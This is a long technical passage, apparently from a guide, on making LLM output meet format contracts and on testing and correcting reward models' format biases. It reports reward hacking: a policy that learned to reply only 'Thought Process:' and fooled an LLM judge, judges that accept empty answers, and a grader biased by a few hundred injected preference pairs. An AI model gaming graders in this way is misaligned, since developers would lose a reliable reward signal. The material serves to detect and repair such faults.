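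Long reasoning seems to make models less likely to obey instructions. When Fu and colleagues continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with rollouts of at most about 1,000 tokens, its obedience rose from 17.14% to 19.05%, but its mathematics score fell from 36.13 to 28.73. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, obedience fell to 14.29% and the mathematics score rose to 39.82. When they repeated the instruction after the reasoning, just before the answer, Qwen3-32B obeyed 59.29% of the prompts instead of 43.81%, but solved 63.81% of the problems instead of 70.00%.

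Later work found a less uniform effect. Wei, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*, trained two base models on mathematics and tested them on IFEval, a common test of checkable instructions. Average success rose by 6.5 points for Qwen3-8B-Base and 7.9 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the share of prompts on which the model succeeded at least once in 32 attempts fell by 9.8 and 11.4 points, respectively. After training, there were more prompts on which the model always succeeded or always failed. This would make it harder to train instruction-following next, because GRPO provides no learning signal on a prompt when every rollout fails.

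Wei and colleagues also checked whether the same answer was both correct and obedient. These are their results on a subset of MathIF, in percent, for versions of Qwen3-8B-Base:

| Training | Correct | Obeyed all instructions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | 25.0 | 9.4 |
| Mathematics | 47.2 | 25.3 | 11.8 |
| Following instructions | 37.7 | 43.1 | 14.8 |

Mathematics training raised accuracy by 11.3 points but did not change obedience, so the share of answers that were both correct and obedient rose by only 2.4 points. In each row, the last figure is close to the product of the other two, as it would be if correctness and obedience were independent. When three quarters of the answers break the contract, about three quarters of any gain in accuracy comes from answers that are correct but unusable. Training on instructions produced more usable answers here, even though accuracy hardly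 changed. Wei and colleagues ran each training setting only once, so the exact sizes of these effects may not hold elsewhere.

Reasoning training can therefore weaken instruction-following, though it doesn't always, and a mathematics score won't show whether it has. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proposes that developers should either include instructions or format in the reward, or test instruction-following separately, which is a reasonable minimum standard.

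### Constrained decoding

Software can also prevent some format errors while the model is writing. A language model produces one token at a time, giving each possible next token $t$ a probability $p(t)$. Constrained decoding works out the set $A$ of tokens that could still lead to a valid output and blocks the rest. It then samples from

$$q(t) = \frac{p(t)}{\sum_{u \in A} p(u)} \quad \text{for } t \in A, \qquad q(t) = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

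*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) describes how the Outlines software library does this. Before the model starts writing, Outlines turns the schema into a finite state machine, which is a set of states and rules for moving between them. One state might be "two letters of the currency code written", which must be followed by a third letter. After each token, Outlines updates the state and looks up which tokens the model may write next.

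Suppose each number is a single token and the model has just written `"total":`. It gives probability 0.5 to a quotation mark, 0.45 to the correct number 118.50 and 0.05 to the wrong number 181.50. The schema requires a number, so the software blocks the quotation mark, and the probabilities of the two numbers rise to 0.9 and 0.1. The correct total is still nine times as likely as the wrong one, because blocking other tokens never changes the ratio between two allowed ones. The software checks that the total is a number but doesn't compare it with the invoice.

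The constraint can even hide an error. If the invoice shows no total, the model may put most of its probability on "not stated". A schema that accepts only numbers blocks those words, so the model has to invent a number. Without the constraint, the reply would have failed to load and someone would have looked at it. A schema should therefore offer a valid way to report missing information.

The measured gains fit this account. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), enforcing a schema raised Qwen3-8B's share of valid tool calls from 84.5% to 100%, but its share of correct calls only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Enforcement did not change the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B or Mistral-7B, which already produced valid JSON every time. *When JSON Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a more extreme case from a test of ordering agents. With enforcement, every object from the small model Gemma-2-2B fitted the schema,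 but only 2.0% had the right meaning, and 41.7% counted as unsafe acceptances.

Larger models also return valid objects with wrong values. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, asked 21 models to extract facts from articles, scanned documents and meeting transcripts. Every model's output met the schema more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the individual values right. In one case the transcript gave a product's target age as 15 to 35 and a model returned "25 to 35", which no schema check could catch. Some of the gap comes from wording, because the strict scoring counted "United States" as wrong where the reference had "American".

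Enforcement also doesn't fully control the format. Verma notes that support for schema features differs between implementations. A decoder that follows a schema also can't check a rule such as "the total must equal the sum of the items". A reply can still run out of tokens before its closing brace, because the decoder only ensures that a valid ending remains possible. According to OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, the feature guarantees that replies follow the developer's schema, whereas the older JSON mode guarantees only valid JSON. Software must also handle refusals, which OpenAI reports in a way that a program can detect.

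Researchers disagree about whether asking for a strict format makes models reason worse. *The Format Tax* (2026) found lower accuracy in every open-weight model it tested (models whose files anyone can download), but little or no loss in recent closed models. Most of the loss came from requesting the format in the prompt, and blocking tokens that would break the format added little to it. Another study, which *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) summarises, found no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) found that blocking such tokens improved results when the prompt and the requested format stayed the same. This is compatible with *The Format Tax*, because a format can lower accuracy compared with free text even if enforcing it works better than only asking for it.

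A sensible precaution is to let the model reason freely first and constrain only the final answer, which recovered most of the lost accuracy in *The Format Tax*. Developers should still test the exact combination of model and software. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), constrained decoding helped weaker models but cut Hermes-4-405B's first-attempt accuracy from 92.5% to 35.0%. On Singh and colleagues' 115 meeting transcripts, turning on enforcement lowered the share of GPT-5.4's outputs that met the schema from 86.9% to 80.8%.

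### Tolerant parsing and retries

A tolerant parser repairs harmless deviations, for instance by removing a code fence before loading the JSON. This would have fixed most of GPT-4's badly formatted code-only replies in 2023. But a fence can hide other faults. Of the 681 fenced replies that failed in Verma's data, only 48.0% passed after the fence was removed. Most of the others had a field that was too long.

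Tolerant parsing becomes risky when the software has to guess. Removing a code fence leaves the answer intact, but taking the first number in a reply may pick up the invoice number instead of the total. Tolerant parsing also hides drift, because the accounting program keeps working while more and more replies need repair. Developers should record the pass rate before and after repair, so they notice the drift before the model makes an error that the parser can't fix.

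Another option is to send the error message back to the model and ask it to try again. In Verma's study, all 475 of Claude Haiku 4.5's first attempts failed because they had a fence. After up to three retries, 451 had succeeded. In the other 24, a field was too long in the first attempt and still too long in the last. The first error message reported only that the reply was not valid JSON, so it gave the model no information about the field's length. Verma suggests removing the fence, checking what is inside and sending back any error found there, though the study did not test this.

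Retries take time and cost money. The program had three steps, so a run needed at least three attempts, but Haiku 4.5 used 9.36 attempts per completed run. A validator also triggers a retry only when it detects a fault, so a well-formed reply with the wrong total passes on the first attempt.

### Fixed versions and regression tests

Pinning a version, which means requesting a specific, dated release of a model, prevents an automatic switch like the one to GPT-4's June version. It doesn't protect against the developer's own changes to the prompt or parser. It also isn't always clear what a developer has pinned. For six of the nine models in Verma's study, the provider returned only a general name that doesn't identify a fixed version.

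Pinning also only postpones the problem, since every upgrade can change the model's formatting. Verma found no code fences in 502 attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 41 in 313 attempts by Sonnet 5. OpenAI has changed the default in the other direction. According to its documentation, quoted in the forum thread *o3 / o4-mini Restore Markdown Formatting*, reasoning models in its API (the interface that programs use) avoid Markdown from the December 2024 version of o1 onwards. To restore Markdown, developers had to put "Formatting re-enabled" on the first line of their instructions.

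This broke programs that relied on the old habit. In *O1 API doesn't separate code blocks with three backticks*, a developer who had changed only the model found that the code fences had disappeared. Willison at first thought the missing Markdown in o3-mini's lists was a bug. When o3 and o4-mini came out, a developer in the *Restore Markdown* thread reported that the special words no longer worked.

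According to OpenAI's guide, as quoted in the forum post *FYI*, GPT-5 also leaves Markdown out of its final answers in the API by default because some applications can't display it. OpenAI's *Model guidance* advises developers to treat GPT-5.5 as a new model family rather than a drop-in replacement, and to tune the output format again on representative examples. If a program needs output with or without Markdown, developers should therefore request that explicitly, even if the current default already provides it.

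A regression test checks whether something that used to work still does. The developer keeps a fixed set of inputs and runs them through the complete system after any change to the model, prompt, schema or parser. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* recommends adding such tests before changing a prompt in a live product, and suggests releasing changes in stages. For the invoice reader, the set should include awkward cases, such as a missing total, two currencies or braces in the invoice text.

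The test set also has to be large enough to catch rare failures. If a new model breaks the contract in 1% of replies, a test of 100 independent prompts has a 37% chance of missing the problem. With 300 prompts, the chance falls to about 5%. Even a large set can't reveal failures on kinds of invoice it doesn't contain, so developers still need to track the pass rate in live use.

### Enforcing a format or training it

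When a program can state a rule exactly, enforcing it in software is usually the better choice. If the accountants rename "total" to "amount_due", a developer can edit the schema in a minute, but changing a trained habit takes more training. Enforcing a rule in software also doesn't affect the model's other behaviour, as training can. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, training on instructions made both models tend to open competition mathematics answers with the word "Answer" instead of working through the problem, and they found correct solutions less often even with many attempts. Forcing the model to begin with step-by-step work recovered some of the loss, because the training had changed how the model started more than what it could do.

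Training on format checks can also teach a model to satisfy the checks with poor answers. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) found that publicly released models obeyed more constraints after such training but gave lower-quality responses.

Training is more useful for requirements that software can check but can't fulfil. For example, a program that cuts a spoken reply off at 60 words can't make those words a complete answer. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) taught a model to draft an answer, check it against the constraint and revise it. On prompts with several constraints, accuracy on the constraint types it had practised rose from 81% to 85%, with a margin of error of five points, so the gain was modest at most. Training may also be worthwhile when a model breaks the contract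 so often that retries become expensive.

Recent large models rarely need such training for an ordinary schema. In *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), GPT-5.6 needed no schema repairs on 250 findings about research software. Sonnet 5 needed one repair and failed twice to produce a valid result. For models like these, checking the values is a better use of effort than training them to follow the format.

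Developers who do train a model should also measure its contract pass rate with enforcement switched off. In the earlier invoice calculation, training reduced that rate from 95% to 26%. A constrained decoder could have kept the measured rate at nearly 100%, and the developers would have discovered the change only when someone used the model without the decoder.

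## Testing a grader for format preferences

Before training starts, a developer can test whether a reward model gives higher scores to solutions that use `\boxed{}` than to those that use "####", the marker that Qwen3-8B stopped using. The developer collects a few hundred solutions, swaps the marker in each and scores both versions. The same test works for any format a grader might favour or penalise.

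### The paired-format test

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, ran this test on seven graders, and much of the later work on format preferences builds on theirs. They took prompts from LMSYS-Arena, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and had seven open-weight models answer them. They picked out answers that contained a pattern, such as bold text, and made a second version of each without the pattern. This gave them 200 pairs per pattern. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the grader scored the version with the pattern higher, counting a tie as half a win:

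$$w = \frac{\text{wins} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ties}}{n}$$

A grader that ignores the pattern should have a win rate close to 50%. How close depends on the number of pairs $n$, through the approximate 95% confidence interval

$$w \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{w(1-w)}{n}}$$

With 200 pairs and a win rate of 50%, the margin is 6.9 points, so any result between about 43% and 57% is compatible with no preference. Ties make the true margin a little smaller, and the Wilson interval is more accurate for win rates near 0% or 100%. The formula assumes independent pairs, so ten pairs from each of 20 prompts give a less precise estimate than 200 pairs from 200 prompts.

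With 200 pairs, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting a grader whose true win rate is 60%. Detecting a 55% win rate with the same reliability takes about 780 pairs. The larger test can be worth running because a small preference is enough to change a policy's format when little else separates the rollouts.

The win rate measures how consistently a grader favours a format, but not how strongly. A reward model's scores rarely tie, so a bolded answer that scores 0.001 higher counts as a full win. Developers should therefore also compute the average score difference, which estimates how much reward the format itself earns, and compare it with the spread of scores among rollouts for the same prompt. A bonus of 0.1 matters little if rollouts typically differ by 2 points, but a great deal if they differ by less than 0.1.

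The best answers to test are the policy's own, on the prompts it will train on. For the invoice reader, that means taking 200 of its JSON replies and putting each one in a code fence under a friendly sentence. It also helps to test both adding and removing formatting. Zhang and colleagues only removed formats from answers that already had them, and a list may read badly when flattened into a paragraph. If the grader also favours lists added to answers written as prose, clumsy flattening can't explain that preference. An LLM judge that compares two answers side by side should get every pair in both orders, because such judges tend to favour the answer that comes first.

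### Checking that only the format changed

A program can do most of the checking for Markdown. It strips the markup from both versions and compares the remaining text. If the versions differ only in bold, that text must match word for word. If the answer has a checkable result, the extractor should return the same result for both versions.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, made 500 pairs of answers by having GPT-4.1 mini write each answer in Markdown and then copy it without the markup. They used pattern-matching code to confirm that the plain versions contained no leftover markers, then read 50 random pairs and found no change of meaning. A sample of that size can miss a rare fault. If 6% of the pairs had changed in meaning, about one sample in twenty would include none of them.

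Turning a list into a paragraph requires rewording, so developers usually use a language model, which may also correct a typo or drop a detail. To control for these extra changes, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a method called RATE, which rewrites each answer twice, first to add the format and then to remove it. The grader compares the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so the extra changes affect both versions and largely cancel out.

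Another safeguard is to use several rewriters. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used three models from different companies and told each to make the smallest possible edit without changing length or content much. If a preference shows up with all three, one rewriter's quirks are unlikely to explain it.

### What the first tests found

These are some of Zhang and colleagues' win rates, in percent:

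| Grader | Bold | Emojis | Exclamation marks | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (LLM judge) | 89.5 | 86.75 | 80.5 | 87.25 |
| ArmoRM | 98 | 55 | 34.5 | 27 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 15 | 28.5 | 64.5 |
| OffsetBias-RM | 77.5 | 28 | 38 | 62 |
| Zephyr-Beta | 37.5 | 26.5 | 72 | 58 |

Only one of these 20 figures, ArmoRM's 55% for emojis, is close enough to 50% to be due to chance. ArmoRM scores several qualities of an answer separately, which was supposed to keep it focused on content, yet it favoured bold in 98% of pairs. Zephyr tended to favour answers without bold. GPT-4 Turbo favoured every format in the table, but its result for links is weaker evidence of a format preference because removing a link also removes a source the reader could check.

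Emojis had a win rate of only 15% with FsfairX, which is a strong preference against them. Zhang and colleagues described the grader as free of bias on emojis because they were looking for graders that favour a pattern. A bias against a format matters as much as a bias towards one, since a grader that penalises a format will train the policy to drop it even where the contract requires it.

The table leaves out lists because some of the paper's figures for them conflict. The paper gives Zephyr's win rate for lists as 50% in one place and 82% in another, and GPT-4 Turbo's as 75.75%, although its wins and ties work out at 71%. The figures for FsfairX and OffsetBias-RM are consistent. OffsetBias-RM is a version of FsfairX that its developers retrained to remove several other biases. The win rate for bold fell from 95.5% with FsfairX to 77.5% with OffsetBias-RM, but the win rate for lists rose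 from 68.5% to 84%. After repairing a grader, developers should therefore repeat all the tests, including those for formats that the repair did not target.

A format preference does the most harm when it outweighs a real difference in quality. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, two answers correctly worked out the length of a building's shadow. GPT-4 chose the second, which used more rigorous notation. When the researchers put parts of the first answer in bold, GPT-4 chose the first. They printed only two examples like this, too few to show how common such reversals are.

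### How a few hundred pairs can bias a grader

To find out how easily a reward model picks up a format preference, Zhang and colleagues trained their own. They started from UltraFeedback, a public set of answers scored by GPT-4, and deleted every pair in which an answer contained bold text or a list. They then added a small number of pairs in which the preferred answer had the format and the rejected one was the same answer without it. The added data changed the reward model's win rates as follows:

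| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Win rate for bold | Win rate for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Each row after the first describes two separate reward models, one with added bold and one with added lists. The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. For lists, 100 pairs or fewer were enough to raise the win rate by 20 points.

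The experiment made the bias easy to inject because it removed all other examples of the format from the training data. The added pairs were the only evidence about the format, and they all showed the same preference. In an ordinary dataset, thousands of other answers with lists would dilute a few hundred one-sided pairs, but when a format is rare, there are few other examples to dilute them. Zhang and colleagues found bold in fewer than 2% of the answers in their data, and a code fence around a JSON object may be rarer still.

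### What the biased grader did to policies

Zhang and colleagues next trained policies with a reward model that they had biased towards both formats. The starting model was a version of Llama-3-8B that rarely used bold. They compared PPO with two forms of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of better and worse answers. In offline DPO, the starting model writes all the answers in advance, and the reward model picks the best and worst for each prompt. Iterative DPO splits the prompts into three rounds and takes new answers from the current policy in each round. The table shows the share of answers with each format on the prompts of AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, and the score on GSM8K, all in percent:

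| Training | Answers with bold | Answers with lists | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 26.96 | 76.9 |
| Offline DPO | 4.2 | 44.8 | 79.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9 | 55.6 | 80.5 |
| PPO | 22.7 | 46.9 | 73.6 |

Bold text became about 11 times as common under offline DPO and more than 70 times as common under iterative DPO, while the mathematics scores rose or fell by only a few points. The policies also won more comparisons on AlpacaEval, but GPT-4 judges those comparisons and has its own format preferences.

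Online methods amplify a format more than offline ones because each round samples answers from the policy that the previous round trained. If 0.37% of answers contain bold, and bold is equally likely on every prompt, only about 2% of prompts will have a bold answer among five samples. On the other 98%, the reward model's preference for bold has no effect. After the first round of iterative DPO, the policy was about as biased as the offline model, which used bold in 4.2% of its answers. At that rate, about 19% of prompts would have a bold answer among five, so the second round could reinforce bold roughly ten times as often.

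A biased grader can also change the output without any training. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. As the number of candidates increased, the share of chosen answers with bold rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%. This experiment used a different version of Llama-3-8B, which already used bold and lists often.

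Such shifts don't require deliberate bias. A published model trained from the same starting point, using iterative DPO with an ordinary reward model, put bold in 41.5% of its answers. That is more than the model trained with the deliberately biased grader, although the published model was also trained on more preference data.

### Where current reward models stand

Two years later, format could still outweigh correctness in widely used reward models. Sun and colleagues tested six of them, all based on Llama 3.1 8B, on RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs correct and incorrect answers in different styles. When the correct answer had the better formatting, the models picked it 84% to 92% of the time. When both had the same formatting, accuracy was 73% to 76%. When the incorrect answer had the better formatting, accuracy fell to between 34% and 54%. The reward model for Tülu 3 scored lowest in this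 last case, choosing the wrong answer about two times in three.

Markdown may not explain the whole gap between the easiest and hardest comparisons. When Sun and colleagues blocked the internal features that respond to Markdown, the average gap shrank from about 42 points to 30. The rest could come from features they failed to block or from other differences in style, such as length.

Some newer reward models are biased against long answers, which a test that checks only for a preference for length would miss. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) audited five reward models, including the then leader on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. For school mathematics problems, they collected a correct and an incorrect solution of about 180 words each, and had a language model stretch the correct one to about 480 words. An unbiased grader should pick the correct solution equally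 often at either length. The oldest model picked it more often when it was long. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, picked it less often when it was long, and so sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one.

The reward models' accuracy also fell by 22.6% on average when a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Fein and colleagues also found that scores correlate with how closely an answer resembles the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1, but for individual models they reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction. These correlations come from ordinary answers, not paired edits, so some other property of the answers could be responsible.

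Preferences also depend on the prompt. Wang and colleagues tested seven formats on Skywork-V2-8B, the same RewardBench 2 leader. On 512 varied prompts, the model favoured only bold. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists. A developer who tested the model only on general chat before training a policy to write instructions would have missed the preference for lists.

### Finding preferences nobody thought to test

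A paired test covers only the formats a developer thinks of. Wang and colleagues used language models to propose more. Their method starts with several answers to the same prompt, each scored by the reward model. One language model looks for properties more common in the high-scoring answers, and another edits answers to add or remove each property. The method keeps properties that the reward model favours and an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, disfavours. It then generates variations on these and repeats the process.

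The reward model gave higher scores to answers with three spaces between words, both on questions about politics and on many other conversational prompts. The search found this after a typo in one sampled answer led the language model to propose "minor spelling errors" as a property. The reward model penalised spelling errors and repeated words, but the next variation, extra space between words, raised the score. The judge favoured the triple-spaced version in only 3% of the pairs used for that step. Most readers would merely find such text odd, but a program that splits a line at every space would get empty fields.

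A wide search will also find preferences that don't exist. If a developer tests 20 formats that a grader ignores, each at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. Wang and colleagues guarded against this by testing the surviving properties on new prompts and applying the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of properties tested. Of the 17 properties that remained, 10 held up for both the reward model and the judge on a further set of prompts.

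*RewardExplainer* (2026) generated explanations for one reward model's choices on 50 pairs of answers, tested them with edited answers, and kept six likely ways to exploit the model. *UNMASK* (2026) searched the data of RewardBench 2 and found that formatting helps to predict which answers the benchmark counts as better, with Markdown headers the main predictor in the factuality section. A reward model might therefore gain points on that benchmark through a format preference, so a paired test is still needed even when the score is high.

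### Answers with no content

An LLM judge can also accept a response that contains only the opening of a solution. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) discovered this when a training run collapsed. They were training Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The judge received the question, a reference answer and the model's response, and had to reply YES if the final answers matched. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. On 5,000 new questions, the trained model replied with only "Thought Process:" 94% of the time, and the judge rated about 90% of its replies correct.

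The run included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01, which was too weak to stop the collapse. The policy's output would be useless to any reader, but a developer who watched only the reward would have seen excellent results.

Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges ten responses with no content, including a blank space, a colon, "Solution" and "Let's solve this problem step by step." They used five sets of questions and recorded how often each judge accepted the empty response. They also measured how well some of the judges agreed with people on ordinary answers, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

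| Judge | Empty responses accepted, average | Highest rate for one response on one dataset | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |

A grader's agreement with people on ordinary answers doesn't show whether it will accept empty ones. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people better than the 7-billion-parameter version did, but accepted empty responses five times as often. A developer who chose between them on agreement alone would have picked the 72B model, which ruined the training run. Averages also hide large differences between datasets. Claude 4 Sonnet never accepted a blank space as an answer on a general set of questions, but did so on 57.7% of the problems in MATH.

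Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference with their own solution instead of with the response. Consistent with this, removing the question from the judge's prompt cut Qwen2.5-72B's average rate on GSM8K from 87.6% to zero. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so the explanation is at best incomplete. Asking judges to reason step by step and taking a majority of five verdicts did not reliably help either, and it more than tripled the average rate for Qwen2.5-7B.

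The judges in this study date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not apply to newer ones. The test costs little enough to run on any judge, and developers can adapt it to their own contract. For the invoice reader, the empty responses could be a blank, a pair of braces, an empty code fence, and an object with the right field names but no values. The judge should reject all of them. If it rejects 300 out of 300, it probably accepts fewer than 1% of such responses.

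### When a format preference is right

Comparing win rates with 50% assumes that format should make no difference, but for many readers it should. Someone following a recipe may well find numbered steps easier to use than a paragraph with the same words, and in that case the steps deserve a higher score. On this view, much of what Zhang and colleagues call bias is a reasonable preference for formats that help the reader.

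Bharadwaj and colleagues provide the best evidence for this objection, because they asked people to judge the same pairs as the graders. For each of five properties, they collected 100 pairs, with three human verdicts on each. Models preferred the version with a list or similar structure 89.5% of the time, which would count as a severe bias by the 50% standard. But people must have preferred the structured version in most of these pairs too, because reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of them, fewer than for any other property. For vague answers and needless jargon, they disagreed on more than half.

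Bharadwaj and colleagues concluded that a grader's win rate should match the human rate. Training against a preference that people share can make a grader worse. When they retrained reward models to disfavour structure, the models' disagreement with people rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. With only 100 pairs, the increase could be due to chance, but retraining brought no improvement.

Zhang and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that even a preference people really hold can cause trouble in training, because a policy can exploit it more easily than it can improve its content. In the data that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined, people chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had structure. If a reward model learns this preference as a small bonus for lists on every prompt, training can push the policy to use lists everywhere, even where people would rather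 read prose. A grader therefore has to favour lists on the right prompts as well as match the average human rate. Skywork-V2-8B may have been doing this when it favoured lists for how-to guides but not in general.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the developer decides which reader the grader stands in for. Human taste is the right standard for a chat window, but an accounting program has no taste, and its contract settles the matter:

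| Reader | Pair | Win rate to aim for |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting program | JSON in a code fence against bare JSON | 0% |
| Accounting program | One order of the fields against another | 50% |
| Speech system | Bold text against plain text | 0% |
| Person in a chat window | Numbered steps against a paragraph | The rate at which users choose the steps for that kind of question |

By this standard, a grader that chooses fenced JSON over bare JSON exactly 50% of the time still fails the test for the accounting program.

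Many companies train one policy to write for several readers, so the grader has to infer from the prompt which format is required. Developers can test this by scoring the same 200 pairs under two prompts, one that asks for bare JSON and one that asks for a reply to an employee. The win rate for the code fence should be close to zero under the first prompt and may be well above 50% under the second. If it barely changes, the grader is applying the same format preference regardless of the reader.

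## Reducing a grader's format preferences

Developers can repair a grader that fails the paired-format test by changing its training data, its training objective or the way it computes a score. The repair also has to work when the grader is used to train a policy, because the policy will write answers that weren't in the test pairs. A method tested by training a policy therefore has better support than one tested only by rescoring fixed pairs.

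### Deleting the affected data

The simplest way to reduce a format preference is to delete every training pair in which either answer has the format. Zhang and colleagues tried this on their UltraFeedback data. When they trained a reward model on all the pairs, answers with bold had a win rate of 89% and answers with lists had 92.5%. When they removed the affected pairs, the rates were 49% and 52.5%, both consistent with no preference.

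Deletion also removed 57% of the data. The reward model's accuracy fell by 3.7 to 7.6 points in each category of RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the smaller dataset. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by training a model on a random 43% of the pairs. Deletion should do much less harm when the format is rare, because if 2% of answers contain bold, it removes at most 4% of the pairs.

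They also trained a policy with a reward model that had learned from data without bold or lists, but both formats became more common in the policy's answers. The reward model still slightly favoured bold but was close to neutral on lists. Perhaps answers with lists were also longer or more complete, and lists spread along with those qualities, which deleting data can't prevent.

### Separate scores for quality and format

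Zhang and colleagues' second method keeps all the data and gives the reward model two outputs, called heads. For each answer, one head produces a quality score $r^A$ and the other a format score $r^D$. During training, the answer's total score is $r = r^A + r^D$. The model learns from people's choices in the usual way, through the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer answer $w$ to answer $l$:

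$$P(w \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)}}$$

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices more probable. This alone gives the two heads no reason to learn different things, so the method adds a second loss, computed over a batch of answers:

$$L_C = |\rho(r^A, n)| - \rho(r^D, n)$$

Here $n$ is the number of bold words or list items in each answer, and $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Minimising the first term pushes the correlation between quality score and formatting towards zero. Minimising the second makes the format score rise with the amount of formatting. The format head captures the part of people's choices that formatting can explain, and the developer discards this head after training.

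Suppose an answer with bold text scores 0.2 higher than a plain one on the quality head and 1.0 higher on the format head. With the two scores added together, the model predicts that people will choose the bold answer 77% of the time. With the quality score alone, it predicts 55%.

The paper reports scoring answers with $r^D$ alone, but this must be a slip. Training makes $r^D$ follow the amount of bold, so using it would push the win rate for bold towards 100%, whereas the reported rate fell to about 50%. An implementation should therefore keep $r^A$.

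Rare formats cause a further problem. If 1% of answers contain bold, about 28% of batches of 128 answers contain none, and the correlation is undefined. Another 36% contain exactly one, so the correlation depends on that answer's score. Zhang and colleagues therefore grouped the pairs by whether they contained the format, and skipped the correlation loss in batches without it. They call this reordering. The table shows win rates and RewardBench accuracy, in percent:

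| Correction | Bold | Lists | Reasoning | Safety | Chat | Chat Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0 | 92.5 | 85.1 | 83.1 | 98.3 | 71.4 |
| Deletion | 49.0 | 52.5 | 81.4 | 75.5 | 92.2 | 64.4 |
| Two heads, bold, no reordering | 56.0 | – | 81.0 | 75.8 | 84.2 | 63.3 |
| Two heads, bold, reordering | 54.5 | – | 88.6 | 83.3 | 98.0 | 72.5 |
| Two heads, lists, reordering | – | 54.0 | 89.4 | 83.6 | 98.4 | 72.9 |
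| Two heads, both, reordering | 50.5 | 53.0 | 89.7 | 82.9 | 97.2 | 72.8 |

Doubling the weight of the correlation loss lowered the win rate for bold further, from 54.5% to 52.5%, and reduced accuracy by about a point or less in most categories. Without reordering, the correction for bold reduced chat accuracy more than deletion did. This problem was smaller for lists because they were about 20 times as common.

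Zhang and colleagues used a corrected reward model to rank eight existing language models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved from third place to first. They didn't train a policy with it, so the evidence for the two-head method covers only scoring.

### Removing format information during training

The Pearson correlation detects only straight-line relationships. A reward model might prefer a few bold phrases to either none or dozens, and the correlation could be near zero despite that preference. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) instead penalise mutual information, which is zero only if two quantities are statistically independent.

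Their method, DIR, trains a small classifier alongside the reward model. For each pair $i$, the classifier receives $h_i$, the difference between the reward model's internal representations of the two answers, and guesses a label $b_i$, such as which answer has the list. If $q$ is the probability the classifier gives to a label, the penalty over a batch of $B$ pairs is

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left[\log q(b_i \mid h_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\log q(b_j \mid h_i)\right]$$

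The first term is high when the classifier guesses correctly. The second is the score it would get on labels taken from other pairs. If $h_i$ contains no format information, the two are equal on average and the penalty is zero. Training alternates between improving the classifier and changing the reward model so that the classifier fails. A score computed from a representation without format information can't depend on the format. (The paper prints the penalty with the opposite sign, which would encourage the reward model to represent the format.)

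DIR brought the win rate to 51.2% for bold and 52.0% for lists. Its accuracy on Chat Hard was 80.1%, well above the two-head method's 72.8%, but on ordinary chat it was lower, at 93.0% against 97.2%. The comparison isn't even. Li and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 8B, but their figures for the other methods match to the decimal those of Zhang and colleagues, who used the older Llama 3 8B. Some of the gain may therefore come from the newer model. In a separate comparison of training time, DIR took 67 minutes and an ordinary reward model took 50.

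Li and colleagues trained policies only with reward models corrected for length. With PPO, answers averaged 679 tokens, compared with 754 for the baseline. For bold and lists, they only scored pairs of answers.

### Correcting a finished reward model

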